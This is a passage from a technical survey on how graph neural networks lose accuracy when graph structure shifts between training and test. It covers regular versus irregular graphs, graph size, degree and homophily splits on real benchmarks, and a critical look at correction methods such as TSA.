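| Closeness, trained on Erdős–Rényi graphs | 0.880 | 0.802 | 0.285 |

Counting each node's edges gives a good betweenness ranking in all three families. The network trained on Erdős–Rényi graphs scored 0.552 on community graphs, which shows that it learned something other than edge counting that works equally well on its training graphs. The community graphs also have about 15 neighbours per node, compared with 30 in the training graphs, so the poor score may be due to the lower degree as well as the communities.

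Training on a mix of all three graph families raised the community score to 0.861. This shows that one network can handle all three, but not that variety helps with a family absent from the training set. The mixed network clearly outperformed the degree ranking only on scale-free graphs.

Repeated training of the same design can also produce networks that transfer very differently. Sana and colleagues report two sets of results for the same five-layer design, under what they describe as the same reduced training conditions. The scores on Erdős–Rényi graphs are close, at 0.827 and 0.798, but those on community graphs are 0.679 and 0.351. A difference this large makes it hard to credit any single design choice with better transfer, and a good score on the training family is little guide to which network will transfer well.

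Sana and colleagues attribute the low closeness score to how distances vary within a graph. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, most nodes are about equally far from the rest, so a node's immediate surroundings predict its rank well. But in a community graph, two nodes with similar surroundings can differ in their average distance to other nodes. The same pattern appeared when they applied networks trained on synthetic graphs to a worm's neural network, an email network and the power grid of the western United States. Betweenness scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.78 and closeness scores from 0.11 to 0.70, and the closeness ranking was especially poor on the power grid.

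### Networks that use an uninformative graph

A network can fit its training graphs with a rule that depends on the edges even when the correct rule does not. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2024) studied this problem, mainly in graph classification, in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*. Their networks have separate weights for a node and for the sum over its neighbours, so setting the neighbour weights to zero would remove the effect of the edges. This is not possible in a GCN, which applies the same weights to a node and its neighbours.

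In one synthetic task, every graph has 20 nodes with random features and random edges. The label depends only on the sum of the features, so the edges are irrelevant. The network reached 94.5% accuracy when trained and tested with the edges and 97.5% when trained and tested without them. When the features stayed the same but the graphs came from different families, accuracy varied and was highest on regular graphs, where all nodes have the same degree.

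Irrelevant or poorly used edges can also hurt performance on real data. On Enzymes, a dataset of proteins, a model without edges reached 64.2%, while four graph networks reached between 58.2% and 60.9%. The edges helped on NCI1, a dataset of chemical compounds, where the model without them reached 72.8% and the graph networks reached between 76.5% and 80.5%.

A single linear layer is enough to explain why training does not remove the neighbour weights. Adding up its outputs over all nodes gives

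$$f = w_1\cdot\sum_i x_i + w_2\cdot\sum_i d_i\,x_i,$$

where $w_1$ holds the weights for the node itself, $w_2$ holds the neighbour weights, and $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$. If every training graph is regular with degree $r$, this becomes $(w_1+rw_2)\cdot\sum_i x_i$. The training data then determine only the combination $u = w_1+rw_2$, and no amount of further data can separate its two parts.

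Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use a known result about gradient descent, which says that it favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights if the classes are linearly separable. That solution is

$$w_1 = \frac{u}{1+r^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{r\,u}{1+r^2} = r\,w_1.$$

At degree 5, the neighbour weights are five times as large as the weights for the node itself. The sum of squares of all these weights is $\lVert u\rVert^2/26$, compared with $\lVert u\rVert^2$ for the solution that ignores the graph. Training therefore leads to the solution that uses the edges, because its weights are smaller.

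This does no harm on other regular graphs, because the output at test degree $r'$ is $(1+rr')\,w_1\cdot\sum_i x_i$, which has the right sign for every $r'$. On a star, where one central node is joined to all the others, the nodes are weighted unequally. With 20 nodes and training degree 5, the centre's features have weight 96 and those of every other node have weight 6, so the centre's features alone often determine the predicted label. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that a change of graph family can produce an error of at least 25% even with unlimited training data.

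| Test graphs, after training on 5-regular graphs | Measured accuracy | Expected with independent, zero-mean features |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, degree 10 or 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Erdős–Rényi, edge probability 0.2 | 100% | 87% |
| Erdős–Rényi, edge probability 0.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Erdős–Rényi, edge probability 0.8 | 100% | 96% |
| Scale-free, 3 edges per new node | 98.0% | |
| Scale-free, 15 edges per new node | 93.2% | |
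| Star | 75.9% | 66% |

The last column follows from the weights above and the variation in degree. The measured accuracies are higher, probably because the feature sums in the test set were further from the class boundary than random sums would be. The graphs rank in the expected order, with the largest drop in accuracy on those with the most uneven degrees.

The guarantee for regular graphs does not apply to node classification, because it relies on summing over all nodes, which makes the neighbour term a multiple of the node term. For a single node, the sum over its neighbours is separate information, so with enough data the network can learn to ignore it. In a node-level test with 4,000 training nodes and labels that did not depend on the graph, accuracy still varied with the graph the network received.

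Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also made real graphs more regular by adding marked edges between nodes of low degree. Accuracy rose for all four architectures on all eleven datasets. For one network on Enzymes, it rose from 58.2% to 61.0%, still below the 64.2% reached without edges. The added edges also shorten the paths between nodes, so the gain may not come from regularity alone.

### Graph size

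Undetermined weights can also explain why some networks fail on graphs larger than those in training. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, trace such failures to differences in local structure between small and large graphs. The output of a $d$-layer network at a node depends only on the node's $d$-pattern, which consists of the node's features, those of its neighbours, and so on up to $d$ hops. If large graphs contain patterns missing from small ones, training on small graphs does not determine the network's output for those patterns.

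One example is counting edges, which a one-layer network can do on graphs of any size. Suppose every node has the feature 1, and node $i$, with degree $d_i$, contributes $w_1+w_2d_i$ to the total. Each edge adds 2 to the sum of the degrees, so the correct weights are $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1/2$. If all training graphs are rings of ten nodes, every degree is 2, and any weights with $w_1+2w_2 = 1$ give the right answer of 10. The weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$ also fit, although they count nodes instead of edges.

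The solution with the smallest squared weights is $w_1 = 0.2$ and $w_2 = 0.4$. Its results depend on the new graph's degrees:

| Test graph | True number of edges | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of 1,000 nodes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 nodes with 4 neighbours each | 20 | 18 |
| 1,000 nodes with 4 neighbours each | 2,000 | 1,800 |

Making the graphs a hundred times larger does no harm if the local patterns stay the same, and a new degree causes the same 10% error at both sizes. Yehudai and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, training on graphs with too little variety leads to a solution that fails on other sizes. In the ring example, gradient descent can move the weights in only one direction, so it would reach the correct pair of weights only from a perfectly chosen start. They also show that standard penalties on large weights do not in general select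 the correct solution.

In the centrality study, accuracy on Erdős–Rényi graphs did not decline steadily as the graphs grew. Kendall's $\tau$ for betweenness was 0.845 at 50 nodes, 0.851 at 200, 0.712 at 500 and 0.821 at 1,000. The score of 0.938 at 5,000 nodes comes from a network trained at that size, so it is not evidence of transfer between sizes.

Li, Koutra and Yan (2023), in *Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data*, note that some earlier studies found good transfer to larger graphs in physics simulations and algorithmic tasks, while others found clear losses. Li et al. attribute the conflict to different applications and different assumptions about what changes with graph size. To find out what changes in practice, they examined five graph-classification datasets of molecules and proteins.

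One study compared the eigenvalues of the graphs' normalised adjacency matrices. On average, the distance between the eigenvalue distributions of two graphs of different size was 2.6 to 3.1 times the distance for graphs of similar size. The study then tested whether cycles explained this. Cycles are closed loops of edges, and they tend to be longer in the larger graphs. Breaking the cycles increased the relative difference between the two distances by 6 to 53 percentage points, and lengthening the cycles in small graphs reduced it by 31 to 41 points.

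The second result is weaker than it looks. Lengthening the cycles left the distance between the eigenvalues of graphs of different size almost unchanged on all five datasets. On BBBP, a dataset of molecules, this distance was 0.00566 before and 0.00565 after. The relative difference fell because the distance between graphs of similar size rose, from 0.00184 to 0.00211.

A difference in eigenvalues also need not affect predictions. An ordinary message-passing network gives the same outputs on rings of any length if all nodes have the same feature, just as it does on the six-node ring and the two triangles. Li and colleagues observe that $d$-patterns capture differences in cycles poorly, and they present this as a gap in the local-pattern explanation. The same limitation means that longer cycles cannot change an ordinary message-passing network's predictions unless the features reveal them.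 Cycle length matters more directly if it helps determine the label. When Li and colleagues gave networks explicit information about cycles, F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) improved by up to 8% on graphs 2 to 10 times larger than those in training.

The analysis by Wang, Cerviño and Ribeiro gives conditions under which transfer to a new graph is guaranteed. In their model, the nodes are random points on a smooth surface of dimension $D$, called a manifold, and edges join points that lie close together. The test graph comes from a slightly deformed surface. No point moves by more than $\gamma$, and neighbouring points move in nearly the same way. The features and target values vary smoothly over the surface, and the network's filters suppress rapid variation. With high probability, the gap between training and test loss is then at most

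$$C_1\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{N}} + C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + C_3\left(\frac{\log N}{N}\right)^{1/D} + C_4\,\gamma.$$

$N$ is the number of training nodes, $\epsilon$ is the largest distance at which two points share an edge, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The first three terms vanish as the training graph grows, but the last does not. A larger training graph therefore approximates the original surface better but does not reduce the effect of the deformation. Smoother filters make $C_4$ smaller but are worse at separating similar components of the features.

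The third term shrinks very slowly as $N$ grows if the surface has many dimensions. Increasing $N$ from 2,841 to 90,941, two of the training sizes in the arXiv experiment, reduces the factor after $C_3$ from 0.053 to 0.011 for a two-dimensional surface, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for a ten-dimensional one.

In the experiment, the gap after edge removal fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training nodes. This agrees with the direction of the bound, but the trend also appeared when only 1% of the edges were missing. Much of the decrease probably comes from reduced overfitting, which would narrow the gap even without a structural shift.

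The theorem covers only changes that come from a smooth deformation. This excludes random edge removal and random edge replacement, which joins points from distant parts of the surface. The theorem also effectively assumes high homophily, because as $N$ grows, edges join ever closer points, whose target values are nearly equal. It therefore gives no guarantee for a shift that makes nodes of different classes more likely to share an edge.

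## Accuracy on real graphs that differ from the training graph

On a real graph, researchers can usually choose which nodes to train and test on, but not which edges change. Tests on real graphs therefore give a realistic estimate of how much accuracy a model loses, but make it hard to tell how much of that loss comes from the changed edges.

### How researchers divide real graphs

A degree split divides the nodes of one graph by their number of neighbours. In the covariate version of the GOOD benchmark, models train on the nodes of highest degree and are tested on those of lowest degree. In the concept version, the training and test nodes both cover the whole range of degrees, but degree is related to class differently in each group. GOOD also splits the arXiv graph by publication year and WebKB by university, using the same two schemes. One of its Cora splits is based on the words in each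 paper, so it mainly shifts the features.

Bazhenov and colleagues split nodes by popularity (PageRank), by locality (distance from a prominent node) and by density. The density split uses the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are connected by an edge. This coefficient is 1 for every node of the two triangles in the six-node example and 0 for every node of the ring. Message-passing networks cannot tell those two graphs apart if all nodes have the same feature, so a density split can change the structure in a way that such networks detect only through the features.

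Two tests with similar names can give very different results. In their 2024 work on invariant learning, Wang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 71.0% for an ordinary GCN on the covariate version of GOOD's time split of the arXiv graph. In the 2025 paper on diffusion by Wu and colleagues, a GCN reached 50.1% on arXiv papers from 2018 and less on later ones. Wu and colleagues trained only on papers up to 2014 and left the test papers out of the training graph, which makes the task harder. The two studies also differ in tuning and network size, so the 21-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of the shift itself.

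The main results of both papers also lack a held-out score on nodes like those in training, so low accuracy can come from either a harmful shift or test nodes that are hard to classify. On GOOD's covariate splits of the arXiv graph, the same GCN scores 58.9% for degree and 71.0% for time. The lower score for degree does not prove that a change of degree is more harmful, because papers with few citations may be harder to classify whatever the training set.

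### High-degree and low-degree nodes

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, report both scores for a degree split modelled on GOOD's covariate version. The 60% of nodes with the highest degree form the training pool, the next 20% are for validation, and the lowest 20% are the shifted test set. The table compares GraphSAGE and Node2vec on five graphs from online shops. GraphSAGE is a message-passing network that combines features from a node's neighbourhood. Node2vec doesn't use node features and learns a vector for each node from random walks.

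| Accuracy (%) | GraphSAGE, in-distribution | GraphSAGE, low degree | Node2vec, in-distribution | Node2vec, low degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElePhoto (photo products) | 84.8 | 71.5 | 75.1 | 60.7 |
| SportsFit (sports products) | 92.9 | 77.5 | 89.0 | 63.7 |
| BookChild (children's books) | 60.9 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 32.3 |
| BookHis (history books) | 84.8 | 82.6 | 79.0 | 69.1 |
| AmazonRatings (products by rating) | 41.3 | 44.2 | 38.3 | 37.0 |

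The size of the loss depends heavily on the graph, both for GraphSAGE and for other models. GraphSAGE loses 13 to 15 points on three of the graphs and 2 on the fourth, and it gains 3 on AmazonRatings. GFT, which first trains on nine graphs, including PubMed and arXiv, and then adapts to the graph in the test, loses 1.4 points on PubMed and 17.9 on arXiv. Node2vec loses much more than GraphSAGE on SportsFit and BookHis, probably because it has almost nothing to learn from when a node has few edges, while GraphSAGE can still use the node's own text.

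Some of this loss would occur without any shift, because a network has little to average at a node with few neighbours. Guo and colleagues also trained the models on ordinary splits and compared their accuracy on the 20% of test nodes with the most neighbours and the 20% with the fewest. On WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles about computer science, GFT was 14.6 points more accurate on the nodes with the most neighbours. OFA and LLaGA lose similar amounts on WikiCS in the degree split, 14.8 and 14.9 points. But OFA had the smallest gap of all twelve methods under ordinary training on WikiCS, so much of its loss in the degree split probably comes from training only on high-degree nodes.

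The same benchmark includes a harsher time split of the arXiv graph, with training papers up to 2010 and test papers from 2017 onward. OFA again lost the least accuracy of any method, at 9.6 points.

### Networks with and without edges on the arXiv graph

A network that ignores the edges is a useful control because it classifies each node from that node's features alone. Once its weights are fixed, changing the edges cannot affect its predictions. Guo and colleagues include no such baseline in their comparison, but Wu and colleagues include a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network without message passing.

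| Accuracy on arXiv papers (%) | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Loss from 2018 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, no edges | 49.9 | 47.3 | 46.8 | 3.1 |
| GCN | 50.1 | 48.1 | 46.5 | 3.7 |
| GAT | 51.6 | 48.6 | 46.5 | 5.1 |
| SGC, linear | 51.4 | 49.2 | 46.9 | 4.5 |

The edges gave GAT a lead of 1.7 points over the MLP in 2018, but that lead was gone by 2020, when all four models were within half a point of one another. That difference is smaller than the MLP's standard deviation of one point between runs. The linear model did as well as the nonlinear ones.

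The MLP does not use edges, so its loss of accuracy comes from changes in the papers' words and in the mix of subjects. If those changes reduce the graph networks' accuracy by the same amount, then the edges account for at most about 2 points of GAT's loss, 1.3 of SGC's and 0.6 of GCN's. This estimate is rough because averaging over neighbours can weaken or strengthen the effect of a change in features, and because the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

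In a second comparison in the same paper, Wu and colleagues removed the observed edges from their own architecture, leaving only attention between all pairs of nodes. This lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on the validation papers from 2015 to 2017, 1.8 on papers from 2018, 1.9 on those from 2019 and 2.6 on those from 2020. The edges were more useful to this architecture on papers further from the training period. The arXiv graph therefore still contains useful information in 2020, but the results for GCN and GAT show that they failed to benefit from it.

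Accuracy also depends on how much weight the observed edges get, which the architecture sets with a multiplier $\beta$. On the arXiv graph, $\beta$ worked best between 0.7 and 1.0, and accuracy fell when it was below 0.5 or above 2. The block-model formulas also suggest that this weight matters, since the best weight for the neighbours depends on degree and homophily.

### Twitch and the protein networks

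In the Twitch test, the networks train on users from one language community and predict a binary label for users from others. The score is ROC-AUC, where random ranking gives 50%.

| ROC-AUC (%) | MLP, no edges | GCN | GAT | SGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (training score) | 75.3 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.7 |
| Spain | 65.2 | 63.8 | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| France | 62.3 | 61.6 | 60.7 | 63.1 |
| Brazil | 65.0 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 64.1 |
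| Russia | 54.9 | 54.5 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| Taiwan | 58.2 | 55.7 | 55.3 | 56.8 |
| Average of the five test graphs | 61.1 | 59.8 | 59.1 | 60.9 |

The MLP beats GCN and GAT on every test graph, and SGC beats the MLP only on the French and Russian ones. The MLP was already ahead on the German graph, where it led GCN by 5.7 points, compared with an average of 1.4 points on the test graphs. Part of the German lead may be overfitting, because those figures are training scores, but the results still don't show that the edges were useful in Germany and stopped being useful elsewhere.

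The gap is much larger for protein networks. The dataset contains twelve networks of yeast proteins, each built using a different method of identifying interactions and containing 143 to 5,003 proteins. Wu and colleagues train on six of them, validate on one and test on five. In one task, the model predicts a protein's current gene expression from its values at the ten previous time steps.

| Root-mean-square error | MLP, no edges | GCN | GAT | SGC |
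|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression, average of test networks | 0.67 | 1.31 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Gene expression, worst test network | 0.77 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Link strength, average of test networks | 0.192 | 0.196 | 0.204 | 0.191 |

For gene expression, GCN's average error is almost twice that of the MLP. A protein's own recent values are the best guide to its next one, and the GCN probably does worse because it mixes them with those of its neighbours before predicting. This mixing would increase the error even if the training and test networks had the same structure. Consistent with this explanation, the diffusion architecture can do best on this task with $\beta = 0$, which removes the observed edges. On the second task, predicting how strongly two linked proteins vary together, the four models have almost the same error.

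An edge-free network that outperforms a graph neural network under structural shift may also have outperformed it without the shift. Comparing the two is therefore informative about the shift only if both are evaluated in the training and test environments, to measure how much the benefit of the edges changes.

### Nodes with unusual neighbourhoods

Mao and colleagues found that nodes in the same graph differ in local homophily, the share of a node's neighbours that belong to its own class. PubMed and arXiv are homophilous graphs, but both contain nodes whose neighbours mostly belong to other classes. Squirrel and Chameleon are heterophilous, but over 20% of their nodes have mostly neighbours of their own class. Most randomly drawn training nodes follow their graph's majority pattern, so a network learns to classify nodes with that kind of neighbourhood.

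Mao and colleagues compared a GCN with two networks that predict from a node's own features alone, an ordinary MLP and GLNN. They included GLNN, an MLP that learns to imitate the predictions of a trained graph network and can match its overall accuracy, to make the comparison fairer. On the two homophilous graphs, the GCN was more accurate than these two networks on nodes with high local homophily but less accurate on nodes with local homophily below 0.4. On the heterophilous graphs, the two networks were often more accurate than the GCN on the minority of nodes that were homophilous, but on Chameleon the ordinary MLP was less accurate than the GCN on every kind of node.

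They then used the pattern to create a deliberate shift, training and validating on majority nodes and testing on minority nodes. GCNII in the table is a deep graph network that mixes a node's original features back in at every layer.

| Accuracy (%) | PubMed | arXiv | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, random split | 89.2 | 73.0 | 58.1 | 75.1 |
| GCN, minority nodes | 51.0 | 34.9 | 32.1 | 43.4 |
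| MLP, minority nodes | 68.4 | 33.2 | 24.6 | 34.8 |
| GLNN, minority nodes | 67.5 | 35.9 | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| GCNII, minority nodes | 67.8 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 41.3 |

GCN loses between 26 and 38 points, far more than in most of the degree splits. On PubMed the edges clearly do harm, since the MLP is 17 points more accurate than GCN on the same test nodes. On arXiv the MLP scores slightly below GCN even though it does not use the edges, so the loss there has a different explanation. Papers that mostly link to other fields probably also have titles and abstracts that resemble those fields, which makes them hard to classify with or without the edges. Mao and colleagues do not report a random-split score for the MLP in this comparison, so one cannot calculate how much of each loss comes from such features.

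The split is also close to a worst case. Selecting these nodes requires the true labels of the test nodes and their neighbours, and a deployed model would rarely have to classify only minority nodes. But large differences in homophily also occur in existing benchmarks. In Facebook-100, a collection of friendship networks from American universities, training and test sets differ in homophily by 0.36 on average. Mao and colleagues suggest that this difference could be the main cause of the accuracy loss on Facebook-100, but they did not test this by changing homophily alone.

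Their more detailed results qualify the link between homophily and accuracy. They sorted test nodes into five groups by how far each was from its closest training node, measured by aggregated features and homophily together and by each separately. Accuracy fell clearly as distance increased on the combined measure. With homophily alone, the three groups closest to the training data showed no clear trend on any of the four graphs. A small difference in local homophily is therefore a poor predictor of errors, while a large one matters. Wang and colleagues later credited this work with the first observation of such a shift and built their alignment method partly on it, which endorses the idea but is not an independent replication of the measurements.

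### Accuracy by depth

According to the linear theory, each additional averaging step increases the share of the class signal that a given fall in homophily removes. If the same holds for real graphs, deeper networks should lose more accuracy under a comparable shift.

The results on real graphs show no such regularity. Wang and colleagues found that the best number of GCN layers varied between splits. Wu and colleagues tried one to six propagation steps in their architecture on the arXiv graph and the protein networks, and the best number again differed from case to case. OFA, which had the smallest loss on the time split from 2010 to 2017, has seven layers, while most of the other models have two or three. But its layers work on a neighbourhood of only two hops, and OFA differs from the other models in many other ways.

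None of these comparisons contradicts the theory, because it predicts how much accuracy falls between two environments, not how high it is in the second. More steps also remove noise, so a deeper network can start with higher accuracy, lose more of it and still be more accurate than a shallower one after the change. A proper test would train the same linear model at several depths and report its accuracy at each depth before and after the edges change.

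Minority nodes seem to be a clear counterexample. Mao and colleagues found that three deeper architectures are more accurate than GCN mainly on these nodes, and slightly less accurate on the majority. They explain this by measuring homophily over several hops. As more hops are included, a minority node's neighborhood becomes more similar to that of its closest training node.

A small calculation casts doubt on that explanation for homophilous graphs. Suppose a graph has two classes of equal size, and ordinary nodes have a local homophily of 0.8, while one unusual node, surrounded by ordinary nodes, has 0.2. The table gives the probability that a random walk ends in the class where it started.

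| Steps | From an ordinary node | From the unusual node | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The difference shrinks with depth, as in the measurements. But the probability for the unusual node stays below one half, so averaging more hops still favors the wrong class, only less strongly. The three architectures have another advantage over a GCN, which is that they can all preserve a node's own features through many layers. On PubMed's minority nodes, GCNII reaches 67.8%, almost the same as the MLP's 68.4%, which suggests that GCNII's gain there comes from relying more on the node itself. In heterophilous graphs with two classes, by contrast, two steps usually lead back to the starting class, so the second hop carries better information than the first.

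### Separating the edges from the features and labels

Splits by year and country change the features, the labels and the edges together. In the arXiv data of Wu and colleagues, the graph grows from 41,125 papers in 2014 to 169,343 in 2020, and the average degree rises from 5.0 to 13.8. They count each citation at both papers, so their average degree of 10.3 for 2018 is about twice the value computed from Liu and colleagues' edge list. Over the same years, subjects grow or shrink and authors adopt new words.

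The average degree of a citation graph can rise even while the test papers have few neighbours. The average covers the whole graph, but the test papers are the newest ones in it. In a graph that ends in 2018, a paper from 2018 is linked to the papers it cites but to almost none that cite it.

A test that separates the causes would keep the trained weights fixed and combine old and new data in all four ways:

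| | Old edges | New edges |
|---|---|---|
| Old features | Starting accuracy | Effect of the edges alone |
| New features | Effect of the features alone | Combined effect |

The same nodes must appear in every cell, with the same labels. If the combined accuracy loss is larger than the sum of the two separate losses, the changes reinforce each other. Retraining the final classifier in each cell would also show how much of a loss comes from weights that no longer suit the graph. Two records of the same users in a social network, taken a year apart, would suit this experiment.

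Citation graphs are less suitable, because a paper's references are essentially fixed when it appears. An old paper gains neighbours only when new papers cite it, and those papers also add their own features to the graph. One could still measure accuracy on the 2018 papers in the graphs that end in 2018, 2019 and 2020. One could then repeat the test after giving each newer paper the features of a random older paper from the same field, which would remove most of the change in vocabulary. Wu and colleagues have the necessary graphs but measure accuracy on each year's papers only in the graph that ends in that year.

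Guo and colleagues ran a simpler test that isolates the effect of the edges. They trained each model on the complete graph, froze its weights and randomly deleted up to half of the edges, leaving the features and labels unchanged. With half of the edges gone, the two most stable of the twelve methods each lost at most 1.4 points, averaged over four graphs (CiteSeer, DBLP, PubMed and WikiCS). OFA lost 5.9 points. DeepWalk and Node2vec, which use no features, lost 9.6 and 9.8 points.

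These losses are much smaller than most losses in the degree and time splits, so models that use features can tolerate many missing edges. The result does not extend to structural shift in general, because random deletion leaves the mix of classes among a node's neighbours unchanged on average. Baranwal and colleagues changed that mix on real graphs, but only by adding random edges. None of these experiments measures how much accuracy a frozen network loses when only the edges change, with real nodes' old edges replaced by the ones they later form.

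## What attempted corrections show about the cause

Corrections can also help show why accuracy falls. On a new graph, the linear model outputs $\hat{A}'^K X W$, so a correction can change the matrix $\hat{A}'$, the weight given to each number of hops, or the final classifier $W$. If changing one part alone restores the lost accuracy, that part was probably the cause. Most published methods change several parts at once, so their ablations, which remove one component at a time, are often more informative about the cause than their best scores.

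### Changing the weights of edges

In the six-node example, deleting the two edges between classes, $c$–$d$ and $f$–$a$, turns the ring into two paths, $a$–$b$–$c$ and $d$–$e$–$f$. Under row normalisation, every node then averages equal numbers, so the outputs return to 1 and −1 at every depth. Under symmetric normalisation, one layer gives 0.91 at $a$ and 1.15 at $b$, because $b$ has more neighbours than $a$ and $c$. Deleting the edges therefore stops the classes from mixing but leaves degrees that differ from those of the triangles.

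On a real graph, one would reweight edges instead of deleting them. Liu and colleagues did this in both their papers on graph domain adaptation. StruRW (2023) changes the edge weights of the training graph until its classes connect as they do in the test graph. Pair-Align (2024) matches the mix of neighbour classes and reweights the classes in the training loss to correct label shift. Both methods train a new model and need the labelled training graph and the unlabelled test graph at the same time.

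Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation*, keep the trained model and reweight the test graph. Their method, TSA, multiplies each message from a node of class $j$ to a node of class $i$ by

$$\gamma_{ij} = \frac{P_{\text{train}}(j \mid i)}{P_{\text{test}}(j \mid i)},$$

where $P(j \mid i)$ is the share of class $j$ among the neighbours of class-$i$ nodes. If homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in a graph with two classes, messages within a class get the weight 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and messages between classes get 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The expected signal after one step then rises from 0.2 to 0.6 times its original strength, as on the training graph.

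The weights restore only the average of each class. On the ring, two thirds of all neighbours share a node's class, so $\gamma$ is 1.5 within a class and 0 between classes. If a layer still divides by three and the self-loop keeps its weight of 1, the output is 0.83 at $a$ and 1.33 at $b$. The class average is 1, but no node has that value. Reweighting also cannot create edges. A model trained on the ring is fitted to a graph where a third of all neighbours belong to the other class, but the triangles have no edges between classes to strengthen.

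Hsu and colleagues justify the weights with a bound on the difference between training and test error. If features and class proportions stay the same, the bound is the error rate of the worst class on the training graph times the largest relative change in a neighbour share, averaged over classes. This bound fails on CSBM graphs. With 20 neighbours and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the one-step classifier gets 1.8% of nodes wrong at $h = 0.8$. If $h$ falls to 0.2, the share of neighbours from the other class rises from 0.2 to 0.8, a relative change of 3, so the bound allows a difference of about 5 percentage points. The actual difference is 96 points. The proof treats the chance of an error, given one neighbour's label, as unaffected by the shift, although it also depends on the labels of all the other neighbours. (The weights still restore the class averages, because that calculation does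 not use the bound.)

### The reliance on estimated labels

TSA weights each edge by the classes of its two nodes, including the class that the model is supposed to predict. It uses the model's own predictions for these classes, which can reinforce mistakes. In the example with $h = 0.6$, suppose the model misclassifies a node but classifies all its neighbours correctly. TSA then weakens the messages from the node's true class and strengthens the others. The expected signal falls from 0.2 to $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 1.33 = -0.23$, which moves the node, on average, from slightly on the right side of the boundary to the wrong side.

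For this reason, Hsu and colleagues reweight an edge only if the model's predictions for both nodes are confident, as measured by entropy. Each prediction's entropy must be no more than a fraction $\rho_1$ of the largest possible value. With two classes and $\rho_1 = 0.5$, a prediction passes if its confidence is at least 89%. But structural shift also distorts confidence. In the earlier calibration example, predictions with 90% confidence were right only 65% of the time after homophily fell from 0.8 to 0.6. The synthetic experiments do not test the filter, because they used $\rho_1 = 1$, which lets every node pass.

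Hsu and colleagues also compared the estimated weights with those computed from true labels. On synthetic graphs, the root-mean-square error was between 0.69 and 2.45, depending on how they obtained the labels. These errors are large for a quantity that equals 1 when nothing has changed. Adding strong noise to the features raised the errors by only 3% to 8%, which Hsu and colleagues take as a sign of robustness, but the estimates were already poor without the noise.

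A near-reversal of homophily is even harder to correct. When homophily rose from 0.04 to 0.78 in a three-class graph, the unadapted model reached 29% accuracy, slightly below chance. The best version of TSA reached 49%, with a standard deviation of 17 points between runs. For the opposite shift, TSA raised accuracy only from 36% to 39%.

### How much the edge weights contribute

TSA also scales the neighbours' messages in each layer by a factor that depends on the node's degree. It trains this factor on the test graph, using the model's most plausible labels as targets. The trained factors give neighbours more weight at nodes of high degree, which is consistent with the block-model formula $\gamma = d(2h-1)$ for the best neighbour weight. Before and after this reweighting, TSA applies an existing method that adjusts only the classifier. Hsu and colleagues tried three such methods. T3A builds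 a prototype for each class from estimated labels and assigns each node to the class with the nearest prototype. Tent adjusts normalisation parameters to make predictions more confident, and LAME encourages similar predictions for nodes with similar representations.

TSA needs the model, the test graph and one table of the neighbour shares in the training graph. The next table compares TSA with the classifier methods alone, using GraphSAGE. The synthetic row is for the larger of two shifts in neighbour classes, and the other rows are averages over all pairs of training and test graphs.

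| Accuracy (%) | No adaptation | T3A | TSA with T3A | Tent | TSA with Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic graphs | 61.1 | 59.8 | 81.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 |
| Citation graphs of different countries | 28.5 | 42.8 | 43.9 | 26.4 | 26.7 |
| arXiv papers of later years | 45.6 | 43.5 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 46.8 |

On the synthetic graphs, TSA scores 21 points higher than T3A alone. On the country graphs, T3A alone gains 14 points and the rest of TSA adds about one more. The country graphs also differ in their class proportions, which T3A handles well, so much of the loss there probably comes from a badly placed class boundary. On the arXiv graph, T3A is worse than no adaptation. A user without test labels could not easily tell which classifier method to choose, and on the real graphs that choice matters more than the edge weights.

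In ablations by Hsu and colleagues, removing the edge weights from TSA with T3A lowered accuracy by 20 points on synthetic graphs under the milder of two combined shifts, but by only 0.2 points on the graph of Russian papers and 1.4 points on the graph of French papers. When they replaced the stored table of neighbour shares with a uniform one, accuracy on Chinese papers after training on US papers fell only from 41.7% to 41.6%, and in the opposite direction from 48.1% to 48.0%. Hsu and colleagues conclude that TSA works without information about the training graph. But if the true neighbour shares make almost no difference, matching them cannot be the main source of the gain on these graphs.

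The evidence for edge weights is stronger in the particle data. When the pile-up level rose from 30 to 140, the F1 score was 19.4% without adaptation, 30.3% with T3A and 37.3% with TSA and T3A together. The average number of neighbours also tripled, so the 7 points that TSA added may come from the edge weights, the degree-dependent factor or both.

### Changing the weight of each hop

*Matcha* splits the accuracy loss into two parts, which also explains why methods that adjust only the classifier can fail. These methods can correct a shift that moves both class means by the same amount, but not the overlap between classes that arises when homophily or degree falls. Matcha therefore changes how the network produces the node representations.

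The six-node example has a similar limit, since no single rescaling can correct the one-layer outputs of both $a$ (1/3) and $b$ (1) on the ring. Two hop weights are enough. A weight of −1.5 on the one-hop average and 4.5 on the two-hop average gives

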